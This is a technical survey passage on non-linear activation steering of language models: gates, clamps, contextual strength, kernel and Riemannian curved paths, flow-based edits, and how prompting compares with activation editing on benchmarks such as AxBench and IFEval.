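The change an affine edit makes, (W − I)h + b, can depend on the activation h. But this change varies at a constant rate along any straight line, so an affine map that leaves a whole region of activations unchanged must leave every activation unchanged. It can't skip all harmless text and edit only toxic text, or stop pushing once an activation has moved far enough. Gates and clamps can do this, because they let the input determine how far to move along a fixed direction. Other methods also let the direction change, so an activation can follow a curve.

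### Steering only where it is needed

A gated edit multiplies the usual push by a number g(h) between 0 and 1:

f(h) = h + g(h)αv

Singh and colleagues edit only the activations nearer the toxic mean, which is a hard gate, where g is either 0 or 1. Conditional activation steering (CAST) tests the prompt's activation against a separate direction from the one it adds, so the condition and the behaviour can be different concepts. For example, it can add a refusal vector only if the activation has a high enough cosine similarity with a direction for medical questions. Dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS) uses the probability from a linear probe at each layer as a soft gate.

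Clamping keeps the component along a direction u, of length 1, within a chosen range:

f(h) = h + [clip(h·u) − h·u]u

Here clip returns a number unchanged if it lies in the range, and the nearest end of the range otherwise. The table shows these edits applied to the toy activation, the target mean and an activation two units beyond the target mean. The gates add v = (2, 0).

| Edit | (0.5, 3) becomes | (2, 1) becomes | (4, 1) becomes |
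| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition without a gate | (2.5, 3) | (4, 1) | (6, 1) |
| Hard gate, open if h₁ is below 1 | (2.5, 3) | (2, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Soft gate, probability of the source class | (1.70, 3) | (2.62, 1) | (4.17, 1) |
| Clamp h₁ to at least 2 | (2, 3) | (2, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Variable strength, 2 − h₁ along (1, 0) | (2, 3) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

Unlike clamping, a hard gate has a jump at its threshold. For example, an activation at h₁ = 0.99 moves to 2.99, while one at 1.01 stays at 1.01.

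### Contextual strength

The last row of the table is an example of contextual linear activation steering (CLAS), in which Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, compute the strength from the activation itself:

f(h) = h + (cᵀh + c₀)v

The direction v comes from a probe. Training then finds a sensing vector c and a constant c₀ at every layer by making example answers more probable. The edit's strength depends on context, but the edit is still an affine map, with W = I + vcᵀ and b = c₀v. It is a rank-one DiReFT edit whose output direction is fixed in advance. At a width of 4,096, fixing the direction reduces the trained parameters per layer from 8,193 to 4,097.

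Hsu and colleagues tested 11 tasks in which the prompt does not mention the wanted behaviour, such as answering in C++, reasoning step by step or translating into Chinese and French. They derived each concept direction from 50 to 200 labelled prompts using a recursive feature machine, a kernel-based classifier, and the sensing vectors for each task from ten example answers. The table gives average accuracy.

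| Strength and direction | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, concept | 51.3 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| DSAS gate, concept | 49.0 | 67.7 | 75.4 | 76.6 |
| Contextual, concept | 58.9 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| Fixed, random | 22.9 | 32.0 | 24.7 | 35.6 |
| Contextual, random | 46.5 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 |

Contextual strength did best in every model, while the gate barely helped. This is weak evidence against gates, because every test prompt called for the behaviour, so a gate never needed to turn the intervention off. A fixed strength was good enough for shifting sentiment or making vocabulary more ornate. The largest gains, of 34 and 35 points, were in step-by-step mathematics and in avoiding repetition.

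Besides using context, CLAS learned thousands of parameters per layer from example answers, whereas fixed steering used a single α for all layers, chosen by grid search. This training can work well even when the direction is meaningless. In Qwen, CLAS along a random direction beat fixed steering along the concept's own direction, so a high score for CLAS doesn't show that v represents the concept.

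The comparison with ReFT is more informative. Hsu and colleagues used rank-one DiReFT, which can express every map that CLAS can, at the same layers and tokens. On the ten tasks other than overcoming refusals, CLAS still scored higher in the three larger models (86.3 against 76.8 in Qwen, for example) but lower in the smallest (58.3 against 65.1). Ten answers were probably too few for DiReFT to learn a good output direction from scratch, and CLAS also had the labelled prompts.

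A variable strength can also change sign within one answer. In one example, CLAS used a single vector per layer to make one field of a structured answer positive and another negative, while the model copied a third field unchanged. *Steer Like the LLM* also varies the strength by token, but learns it by imitating a prompted model.

### Choosing between several edits

In *Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) train several edits and choose one for each input, instead of varying the strength of a single edit. For TruthfulQA questions that a model got wrong, they subtract the activation for the model's answer from the activation for the correct one. These differences vary widely in length and direction, and they conclude that no single edit can correct them all. The conclusion may be right, but the variation is weak evidence for it,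 because each difference also reflects the wording of the two answers. The differences would therefore vary even if truthfulness were a single direction.

Yu and colleagues place K low-rank adapters, each using the DiReFT formula, at one layer and token position. Each training example updates only the adapter with the lowest loss on it, so the adapters specialise. At inference, the correct answer is unknown, so the method applies every adapter and keeps the one that gives the most confident (lowest-entropy) prediction. Yu and colleagues call the result piecewise affine because inputs that share an adapter undergo the same affine map.

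If R is the average loss with the best adapter for every example, L is the largest possible loss and η is the share of examples that go to the wrong adapter, the average loss is at most

R + Lη

Suppose that L = 1, R = 0.2 and a single adapter has a loss of 0.3. Routing is then certain to achieve a lower loss than the single adapter if it goes wrong less than 10% of the time. Confidence may be a poor guide for routing on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit plausible but false answers.

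A gate protects inputs that need no edit. It makes a small test edit with a separate adapter, measures how far the activation shifts at each later layer and takes the median. The full edit goes ahead only if this median exceeds a threshold. (As printed, the threshold is the 10th percentile for inputs that need no edit, which would let 90% of them through. Blocking 90%, the stated aim, requires the 90th percentile.)

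### Steering in transformed coordinates

A linear edit can become non-linear when it is made after a change of coordinates. Spectral editing, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2024, has a version that works this way. In outline, the linear version keeps the directions in which a model's activations covary strongly with those from truthful text and weakly with those from untruthful text. The non-linear version applies an invertible function φ to the activation h, makes the same kind of projection P in the new coordinates and maps the result back, giving φ⁻¹(Pφ(h)).

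*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) gets its new coordinates from kernel PCA. The kernel compares two activations x and y by computing (xᵀy + γ)ᵖ, where γ is a constant and p is 2 or 3. With p = 2, this equals the dot product of two much longer lists, one for each activation, which contain the activation's entries, their squares and the product of each pair. At a width of 2,048, each list has about 2.1 million squares and products. Kernel PCA finds the main directions of variation among these lists without computing them.

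The researchers express the training activations in these coordinates and take the difference between the class means, rescaled to length 1, as the direction ẑ. At each new token they compute

f(h) = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αẑ) + r

where φ(h) holds the activation's kernel PCA coordinates. Most points in the new space match no activation exactly, so φ⁻¹ is an approximation built from the training activations. The residual r = h − φ⁻¹(φ(h)) restores whatever the coordinates missed. With α = 0 the edit therefore returns h, unlike the SAE method that replaces h with its reconstruction. With p = 1 it reduces to adding a fixed vector.

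Curveball's results against difference-in-means are mixed, although Raval and colleagues report consistent improvements. Across eight concepts and two small models, Curveball had the larger effect in ten comparisons and the smaller effect in five, with one tie. It had the larger effect in seven of the eight comparisons on multiple-choice behaviours, but in only three of the eight on personality traits in written answers. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, difference-in-means raised rudeness by 86 points and Curveball raised it by 26.

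Curveball's largest advantage over the straight vector was on accepting correction in Phi-3.5-mini, where it raised the probability of the matching answer by 93 percentage points, compared with 2 for the straight vector. The straight vector hardly affected any multiple-choice behaviour in that model but raised the four personality traits by 61 to 90 points, so the strengths tried on the multiple-choice questions may have been too small. A step of length 1 in kernel coordinates can also be much longer in activation space, so the same α does not move activations the same distance in both methods.

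Raval and colleagues also try to show directly that activation space is curved. They trained autoencoders to compress activations into codes, then compared the straight-line distance between two codes with the shortest distance between them measured in activation space. The ratio of the second distance to the first often differed from 1, and they take this as evidence against linearity. But a ratio other than 1 doesn't establish curvature, because codes have no natural scale. If the decoder just multiplied every code by 3, every ratio would be 3 even though activation space would be flat.

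Their synthetic test is better evidence about when the method helps. They placed two classes on patches of a sphere and varied the curvature. The two methods performed about equally on nearly flat patches, but Curveball stayed much closer to the data on strongly curved ones.

### A low-rank edit with a changing direction

Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention*, make a low-rank edit non-linear by letting one of its matrices depend on the activation:

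f(h) = (I + L(h)Rᵀ)h + s

Here h combines the outputs of all the attention heads in one layer. R is a fixed d × k matrix and s is a fixed shift. Column i of L(h) is tanh(wᵢ ⊙ h + bᵢ), so every entry lies between −1 and 1. If the weights wᵢ are all zero, L is constant and the edit is a low-rank affine map.

In the toy example, let k = 1, R = (0, 1)ᵀ, w = (1, 0), and b and s be zero. For h = (0.5, 3), Rᵀh = 3 and L(h) = (tanh 0.5, 0) ≈ (0.46, 0), so the edit sends h to (1.89, 3). It would send (0.5, −3) to (−0.89, −3), because the second coordinate multiplies a function of the first. An affine map can't produce this interaction. Being low-rank also restricts the edits less here than in ReFT. L(h)Rᵀ has rank at most k for any one input, but L(h) points in different directions for different inputs, so the edits as a whole can span many more dimensions.

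Training does not use the model's output. For each question, Jiang and colleagues fit an ellipsoid around the activations for good answers and shift its centre further from those for bad answers. They then train the map to bring both kinds of activation inside. With D for the distance of an edited activation from the centre, measured relative to the ellipsoid's spread, and √ρ for the distance to its boundary, the loss is

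[max(0, D − √ρ)]²

Each question has fewer than ten answers, far too few to estimate a separate covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions, so all the questions share one.

On TruthfulQA's combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness, LLaMA-7B scored 21.2 without an edit, 26.5 with inference-time intervention and 31.5 with the non-linear edit. The non-linear edit outscored inference-time intervention by 3.7 points in Llama 2 13B Chat and by less than one point in Llama 3 8B. The main comparisons do not include the same edit with a constant L, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from non-linearity rather than from the ellipsoid objective.

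### Following a fitted curve

When a concept's values have a known order, a researcher can fit a curve through their activations and move along it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, did this in May 2026 for weekdays, months, letters and ages. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations at layer 28 over all the questions with the same answer. They then fitted a smooth curve s through these averages, with a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open curve for letters and ages. If h₀ and h₁ are the averages for the starting and target values, and u₀ and u₁ are their positions along the curve, the two kinds of path are

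straight: (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

where t runs from 0 to 1. The researchers replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points from each path and recorded its output probabilities.

On the curved path, the probability moved steadily from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words were sometimes more probable than any single day. This happens because the straight path cuts across the circle. On an ideal ring of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday lies only 0.22 from the centre, where no day's activations lie.

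Wurgaft and colleagues measured naturalness as the distance from each output to the nearest output on a second curve, which they fitted to the unedited model's probabilities. The distance between probability distributions p and q is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is 0 when they are identical. For example, an even split between Monday and Wednesday is 0.80 from a distribution with 80% on Tuesday and 10% on each neighbouring day. For weekdays, the total distance was 0.34 along the curved path and 0.93 along the straight one. Across the four concepts, the total was lower for the curved path by an average factor of 2.8.

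Both paths end at the same activation, so following the curve doesn't help if the goal is only to turn Monday into Thursday. The curve matters for partial edits, such as making an answer somewhat older or somewhat later in the week. However, Gupta and colleagues found that the arcs between neighbouring days are mostly empty, so the fitted curve passes through real states at the days themselves but interpolates between them.

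Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a similar effect for a continuous quantity. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers with a standard deviation of 100, and its predictions for the next number came to match the distribution. They then moved activations for lists with a mean of 300 halfway towards those for a mean of 700. Moving them in a straight line shifted the predicted mean to 500 but made the predictions far too spread out. Moving them along a fitted curve largely avoided this. Averaging the token scores for two bell curves of equal width gives a bell curve of the same width halfway between them, so the distortion isn't an inevitable result of the output format and seems to come from how the model encodes the mean.

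### Straight lines as shortest paths

Riemannian geometry puts straight and curved steering into one framework by changing how we measure distance. A metric G assigns a positive definite matrix G(h) to each activation, which sets the cost of a small step from there in any direction. The length of a path π(t) is

∫ √(π′(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π′(t)) dt

where π′ is the path's velocity, and steering means following the shortest path to the target. If G is the identity matrix everywhere, this is ordinary length and the shortest path is a straight line. Adding αv is then a walk along the line from h to h + αv.

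Under other metrics, a curved path can be shorter than a straight one. On the ring of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday has Euclidean length 1.95 and the arc has length 2.69. If a metric counts each unit of distance off the ring as more than about 1.4 units on it, the arc becomes the shorter path. Wurgaft and colleagues describe a metric of this kind, which assigns greater length to steps through regions where activations are rare, and another that measures a step by how much it changes the model's output. The framework doesn't show which metric is right, since nearly any smooth path is the shortest one under some metric.

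Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, learn the metric, which removes the need for labelled averages or a known order. They train a small network φ so that the distance between two codes φ(h) matches the difference between the model's outputs for the two activations. With J for the matrix of φ's derivatives at h, the metric is

G(h) = JᵀJ + εI

Without the small constant ε, steps that do not change the code would carry no penalty. The table compares the unnaturalness of the paths in both papers. Lower is better, but the papers use different scales.

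| Concept | Wurgaft and colleagues: straight | Fitted curve | Oozeer and colleagues: straight | Fitted curve | Learned metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

In the second study, the fitted curve had almost no advantage over the straight line. Neither path steered well, though, so this isn't clear evidence that the earlier result fails to replicate. For weekdays, both made the target day the most probable answer only 29% of the time, even at the end of the path. Oozeer and colleagues edited 64 dimensions of the activation for these two methods but all 4,096 for the learned metric, which reached the target day 76% of the time. When they restricted learned networks to the same 64 dimensions,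 none of the 22 versions they ran steered better than the straight line. The learned metric's gains may therefore come from editing the whole activation. Oozeer and colleagues leave the obvious control, a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions, to future work.

They also computed the output-based metric exactly for weekdays, and its paths differed from the learned ones by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. They take this as proof that the learned network is a good substitute. But the paths would also agree this closely if both barely deviated from a straight line.

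### Steering as a flow

Flow-based steering moves an activation in several small steps and recomputes the direction after each one. In FLAS (flow-based activation steering), by Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, a network v takes the current activation, the elapsed time and a written description c of the concept, and returns a velocity. N steps over a total time T give

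hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

starting from h₀ = h, with h_N as the output. T controls the strength. If v returns the same vector for every activation and time, the result is h + Tv, ordinary addition. Taking several steps doesn't make an edit non-linear by itself, because several affine steps combine into one affine map. The non-linearity comes from the network, a transformer block that also uses information from other tokens.

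Jin and colleagues trained one such network, FLAS, to raise the probability of text that shows a given concept. They trained it on about 16,000 concepts and tested it on *AxBench*, where the score is the harmonic mean of ratings for the concept, instruction following and fluency, each from 0 to 2. On concepts absent from training, Gemma-2-2B scored 1.015 using FLAS with three steps, compared with 0.762 using prompting and 0.608 using HyperSteer, a network that generates a steering vector from a description. HyperSteer has more than 26 times as many parameters as FLAS, so size doesn't explain FLAS's higher score.

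The number of steps mattered less than the network. One step scored 0.837, two scored 0.970, and ten scored 1.020, which was not clearly better than three. The paths bent early, with the first steps pointing in quite different directions from the later ones. The direction of the total push also differed between tokens, with an average cosine of only 0.29. These measurements describe the solution that training found, but they don't show that good steering requires it, because Jin and colleagues did not train an affine velocity of similar size.

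### Are non-linear maps better?

Few experiments test this directly. Wehner and colleagues based their verdict on very few comparisons, and the newer papers usually change other things along with the shape of the map. FLAS has 97.6 million trained parameters, compared with 2,304 in one steering vector for the same model. That is about 6,100 parameters for each of its 16,000 concepts, but the concepts share what the network learns. Jiang and colleagues also changed the training objective, and Oozeer and colleagues changed how much of the activation they edited.

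Which kind of map works better probably depends on the amount of data. In a toy study, Krasheninnikov and Krueger found that more expressive maps could achieve better results, but simple ones did better when data were scarce. Hsu and colleagues' result fits this pattern. With ten example answers, CLAS usually beat the more flexible edit that contains it as a special case. In Jin and colleagues' work, scores on new concepts were still rising at 16,000 training concepts. Someone with a few dozen examples of one behaviour has little reason to start with a non-linear map.

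Even if a non-linear map outperformed a linear one in a fair comparison, that would not show that the model represents the concept non-linearly. Suppose normal activations lie on the curve h₂ = h₁² and the concept is h₁, a straight direction that a linear probe could read perfectly. Adding (2, 0) to (0, 0) gives (2, 0), but normal activations with h₁ = 2 have h₂ = 4. A curved edit that ends at (2, 4) might work better because the later layers have learned to process activations like that one. The ellipsoid objective of Jiang and colleagues explicitly rewards closeness to normal activations, and Curveball's mapping back to activation space encourages it. A useful control would be to add a straight vector and then move the result to the nearest normal activation.

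A curved path doesn't imply a non-linear map either, since the rotation that advances every weekday is linear.

Sarfati and colleagues have better evidence of non-linear representation for their number lists. Separate linear probes identified the mean with 87 to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer, but a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 was less accurate on pairs of means further from these. If the model represented the mean as a position along a single direction, the same probe direction should have worked for every pair.

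Wurgaft and colleagues also ran their experiment in reverse. They chose a smooth path through the model's natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without rewarding closeness to the fitted curve. The resulting activations followed that curve much better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for the line. For age, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. This suggests that the later layers use the curved arrangement. But the search covered only the 32 dimensions along which normal activations vary most, which favours solutions near the curve. The search also took place at layer 28 of 32, where the answer is nearly complete and activations might be expected to resemble outputs. The test requires concepts whose values are possible answers in a known order, so it can't yet be applied to refusal or sycophancy.

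## Prompting compared with editing activations

Prompting is the natural baseline for every method described so far because it needs no access to the model's activations, no labelled examples and no search for a layer or strength. A 2025 survey of representation engineering found 18 papers in which editing controlled the target concept better than prompting, and seven in which prompting did better. The survey warns that most of these comparisons come from papers proposing an editing method, where there was more reason to tune the edit than the prompt. Only seven of the surveyed papers compared the two approaches' effects on general abilities. Editing preserved these abilities better in four, prompting did in two, and one found no difference.

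### The AxBench ranking

*AxBench*, the largest direct test, found the opposite. Wu and colleagues edited instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from machine-written descriptions of sparse autoencoder features and ranged from the Golden Gate Bridge to syntax errors in code. GPT-4o mini wrote the training answers that contained a concept, and Gemma wrote the ordinary ones. In the prompting condition, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the user's request.

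They tested the methods on ten general requests per concept. For vectors, they tried 14 strengths, picked the best on five of the requests and reported the score on the other five. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency, and the answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5. Any rating of 0 makes the score 0, so a fluent answer about the bridge scores 0 if it is irrelevant to the request.

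| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
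| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Wu and colleagues ran full fine-tuning only on the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, and for only 20 concepts, so that method's rank is uncertain. They group LoReFT with fine-tuning, which leaves ReFT-r1 as the best "steering" method, 0.35 behind prompting on average. But LoReFT also edits activations, and it trails prompting by only 0.15. That gap comes entirely from the larger 9B model. Prompting and LoReFT scored about the same on Gemma-2-2B, but the 9B model was much better at following the written instruction, while LoReFT scored only slightly higher on it.

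The high score for prompting is credible partly because the researchers invented ReFT-r1, a competing method, and so had reason to prefer the opposite result. The low score for sparse autoencoders is less conclusive, because the automatic descriptions often miss a feature's broader meaning and the autoencoders for the 2B model were trained on its base version. Choosing features with the labelled examples made the autoencoders much better at detecting concepts but slightly lowered their steering score, to 0.157.

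### Why the comparisons disagree

Bias in the surveyed papers is one likely reason the results differ, but the comparisons also measured different things. Most of the surveyed papers tested control of broad behaviours such as truthfulness or harmfulness. *AxBench* mainly tests topics and textual features, which are easy to name in a prompt. The survey counted ReFT as an editing method, and its main tally did not include damage to fluency and relevance, which *AxBench* penalises heavily.

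The comparison also depends on whether the goal is to add a concept or remove one. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, June 2026) tested both goals on four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The addition tests used 60 concepts, such as carrots and socks, and open-ended prompts such as "Tell a story". The removal tests used prompts designed to provoke toxic text. The paper compared prompting and LoRA fine-tuning with inference-time intervention, contrastive activation addition and Linear-AcT.

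Prompting and fine-tuning were better than activation edits at adding concepts and produced more fluent text. When an activation edit did add the concept, the model often repeated it. One model wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. All three activation methods were better than prompting and fine-tuning at reducing toxicity. Prompting may have done worse here because the provocation that followed the instruction to avoid toxicity weakened the instruction's effect. However, toxicity was the only concept tested for removal, and a more elaborate prompt might have worked better.

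Instruction tuning also made a large difference. In the instruction-tuned models, the activation methods barely added the concepts, and most of the edited text was indistinguishable from unedited text. Stronger edits might have worked, since Panickssery and colleagues steered chat versions of Llama 2. Still, this difference could help explain the disagreement, because *AxBench* used only instruction-tuned models, while 164 of the 229 experiments in the survey used models without preference training. The few papers that compared the two kinds of model directly are split on whether preference training makes steering harder.

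Many studies use perplexity to check an edit's side effects, but Macocco and colleagues found that this can be misleading. Across their combinations of model and method, perplexity had a rank correlation of zero with fluency ratings from a language model, and those ratings mostly agreed with human ones. Repetitive text gets a low perplexity because it is predictable, while original writing can get a high one. The share of distinct words matched the fluency ratings much better, with a correlation of 0.81.

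### Later results on AxBench

Several newer edits match or beat prompting on *AxBench*. *Steer Like the LLM* collects these scores for layer 20:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| One vector, trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| LoReFT, trained with RePS | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Prompt steering replacement, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

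Reference-free preference steering (RePS), like BiPO, trains on preferred and rejected answers, but its loss doesn't compare the edited model with the original. A single vector trained with RePS was much more effective than ReFT-r1, though still worse than a prompt. LoReFT trained with RePS beat prompting on the smaller model, but on the larger one it scored slightly lower than LoReFT trained with the ordinary next-token loss (0.757 against 0.777).

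Jin and colleagues' flow-based edit also beat prompting on new concepts. The 2025 conclusion that prompting outperforms all existing methods therefore no longer holds on the benchmark it was based on. But unlike prompting, the edits that now lead on both models learn from a stronger model's answers, and they train large networks or intervene at every layer.

A prompt can also tell a model to leave out a concept, but a user can override that instruction with another prompt. According to Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025), a post by the lead author of *AxBench*, edits trained with RePS resisted such attacks where suppression by prompt failed. RePS suppressed concepts about as well as next-token training on Gemma-2 and better on the larger Gemma-3 models. The resistance is plausible because the edit stays in place whatever the user writes, while an instruction is text in the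 same context as the user's prompt. A prompt could still push activations in the opposite direction to the edit. The post gives no success rates and its author helped develop RePS, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

### A prompt as an activation edit

Prompting also changes activations. At every layer, each prompt token provides a key and a value to each attention head. Later positions attend to the prompt tokens and mix those values into their own activations, and the changes accumulate across layers.

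*Steer Like the LLM* (May 2026) measures the total change at each layer. The researchers prompt a model to be sycophantic, for example, and save its answer. They then run the model on the same question and answer with and without the instruction. At answer token i, the prompt's edit is

Δᵢ = hᵢ (with the instruction) − hᵢ (without it)

Adding a steering vector would reproduce this edit exactly only if Δᵢ were the same at every token. In Llama-3.2-3B, its length varied greatly, from almost nothing at some tokens to a large push at others. The paper therefore proposes prompt steering replacement (PSR), which keeps one direction but computes a strength for each token from the activation there:

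f(h) = h + α ReLU(wᵀh + b) v

The formula resembles Hsu and colleagues' contextual strength, but the ReLU can make the edit zero over a whole region of activations. With α = 1, w = (−1, 0), b = 2 and v = (1, 0), the formula is the clamp that keeps the toy example's first coordinate at 2 or above.

Training adjusts w, b and v to minimise the squared difference between edited and prompted activations, using only answers in which the prompt worked. Editing a single layer can miss part of the prompt's effect, because tokens keep attending to the prompt in later layers. A second version therefore edits every layer.

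The researchers tested PSR on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They adjusted each edit's strength until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then measured how strongly the trait appeared, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
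| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained fixed vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Both kinds of edit in the table were trained to match the prompted activations. Letting the edit's strength vary by token helped considerably when the edit covered one layer, but hardly at all when it covered every layer. Most of the improvement over difference-in-means therefore comes from imitating the prompt and editing all layers. With fixed vectors at every layer, the model's attention may be enough to concentrate the effect on the right tokens.

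The all-layer version of PSR can closely imitate a prompt. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, a differently worded prompt for the same trait matched the original prompt's activations less closely than PSR did from layer 10 onwards. On *AxBench*, PSR's advantage over prompting came from including the concept more often, but in the 2B model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the request.

PSR did worse on IFEval, which uses a script to check whether a model has followed formatting instructions. These are the percentages of instructions followed. The PSR versions here were trained to make correct answers more probable, which usually worked better on this test than training them to imitate activations.

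| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No instruction or edit | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| PSR, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| PSR, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompting | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Prompting and one-layer PSR | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

For several types of instruction, the imitation error hardly fell during training, so one direction per layer was probably not enough. Five of the twelve types also contain a detail that varies, such as the number of sections to write. PSR trains only one edit for each type, so the edit can't adjust to that detail. Excluding those five types, the all-layer version beat prompting in three of the four models.

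Combining the two methods worked best, but it slightly reduced coherence in most models. The 2025 survey also found that all four papers that combined editing with prompting, fine-tuning or a decoding method reported better control from the combination than from either part alone.

### Steering only at the start

A prompt comes before the answer but affects everything the model writes. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (October 2026) asked whether a brief edit at the start could do the same. They first showed how, in one attention head, an edit to an existing token can replace an added prompt token.

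A head's output is a weighted average of the values at all positions. Suppose that the last token of the question has weight a and value y, and an added prompt token has weight aₚ and value yₚ, before the head divides by the total weight. An edited last token contributes as much as both tokens together if it has

weight a + aₚ and value (ay + aₚyₚ) / (a + aₚ)

For example, suppose the rest of the context has total weight 4 and values of 0. If the last token has weight 1 and value 2, and the prompt token has weight 3 and value 6, the output is (2 + 18)/8 = 2.5. Replacing those two tokens with one token of weight 4 and value 5 gives the same output.

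An edit can usually produce the required weight and value because moving the activation along some directions changes the weight without affecting the value. The theorem holds if there is at least one such direction.

This match is exact for one head and one query, with all other activations held fixed. The same edit works for some other queries, but the set of queries it works for generally shrinks as the prompt gets longer. All the heads in a layer share the same edited activation, and there may be no edit that suits all of them.

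Prefix steering adds an ordinary steering vector at the last prompt token, and sometimes at the next few positions, then stops. The edit can still influence later tokens, because the model can attend to the edited positions and continues from whatever the edit made it write first. In one example, an edit at a single token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it then refused a harmful request without further steering.

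Zhu and Zhu tested prefixes of one and five tokens on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Three of the five tasks involved safety, positive sentiment and politeness. The other two required the model to write its final answer to a mathematics problem in a LaTeX box or in plain text. Short prefixes often kept much of the control of steering throughout the answer, and they reduced accuracy less. The formatting tasks are the best evidence that the effect lasts, because the model had to work through the problem before writing its answer.

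Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave better control on safety and plain-text answers. The models may already tend to box mathematical answers, in which case the plain-text instruction has to suppress a default behavior. This fits the earlier evidence that prompts are better at eliciting behaviors than at suppressing them.

The advantage over full-length steering may be smaller than measured, because added vectors were tested only at strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of an activation. The best strength for full-length steering could easily lie between two of these values, and a finer search might reduce the damage that steering does.

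### Activations that no prompt can produce

PSR shows that an edit can closely imitate a prompt. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, April 2026) considers the reverse and proves that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering.

Editing activations can produce states that no prompt can, because prompts consist of discrete tokens. With a limit on length, there are finitely many prompts, so they can reach only finitely many points in activation space. Adding a vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of moving an activation exactly onto one of those points.

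A difference-in-means vector depends on the model's weights, so it isn't random in this way. The proof therefore treats the squared distance between a steered activation and one from a given prompt as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance is positive, which rules out the first case. They also show that if someone designs a vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

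The theorem assumes real-analytic activation functions, such as GELU, initial weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of training steps. It also treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them.

Exact equality between activations is a very strict test. The theorem would also apply to a random vector a billionth as long as a normal steering vector, even though adding it would have no practical effect. Two differently worded prompts also almost surely produce different activations. The proof therefore does not settle whether some prompt produces activations close enough to cause the same behaviour.

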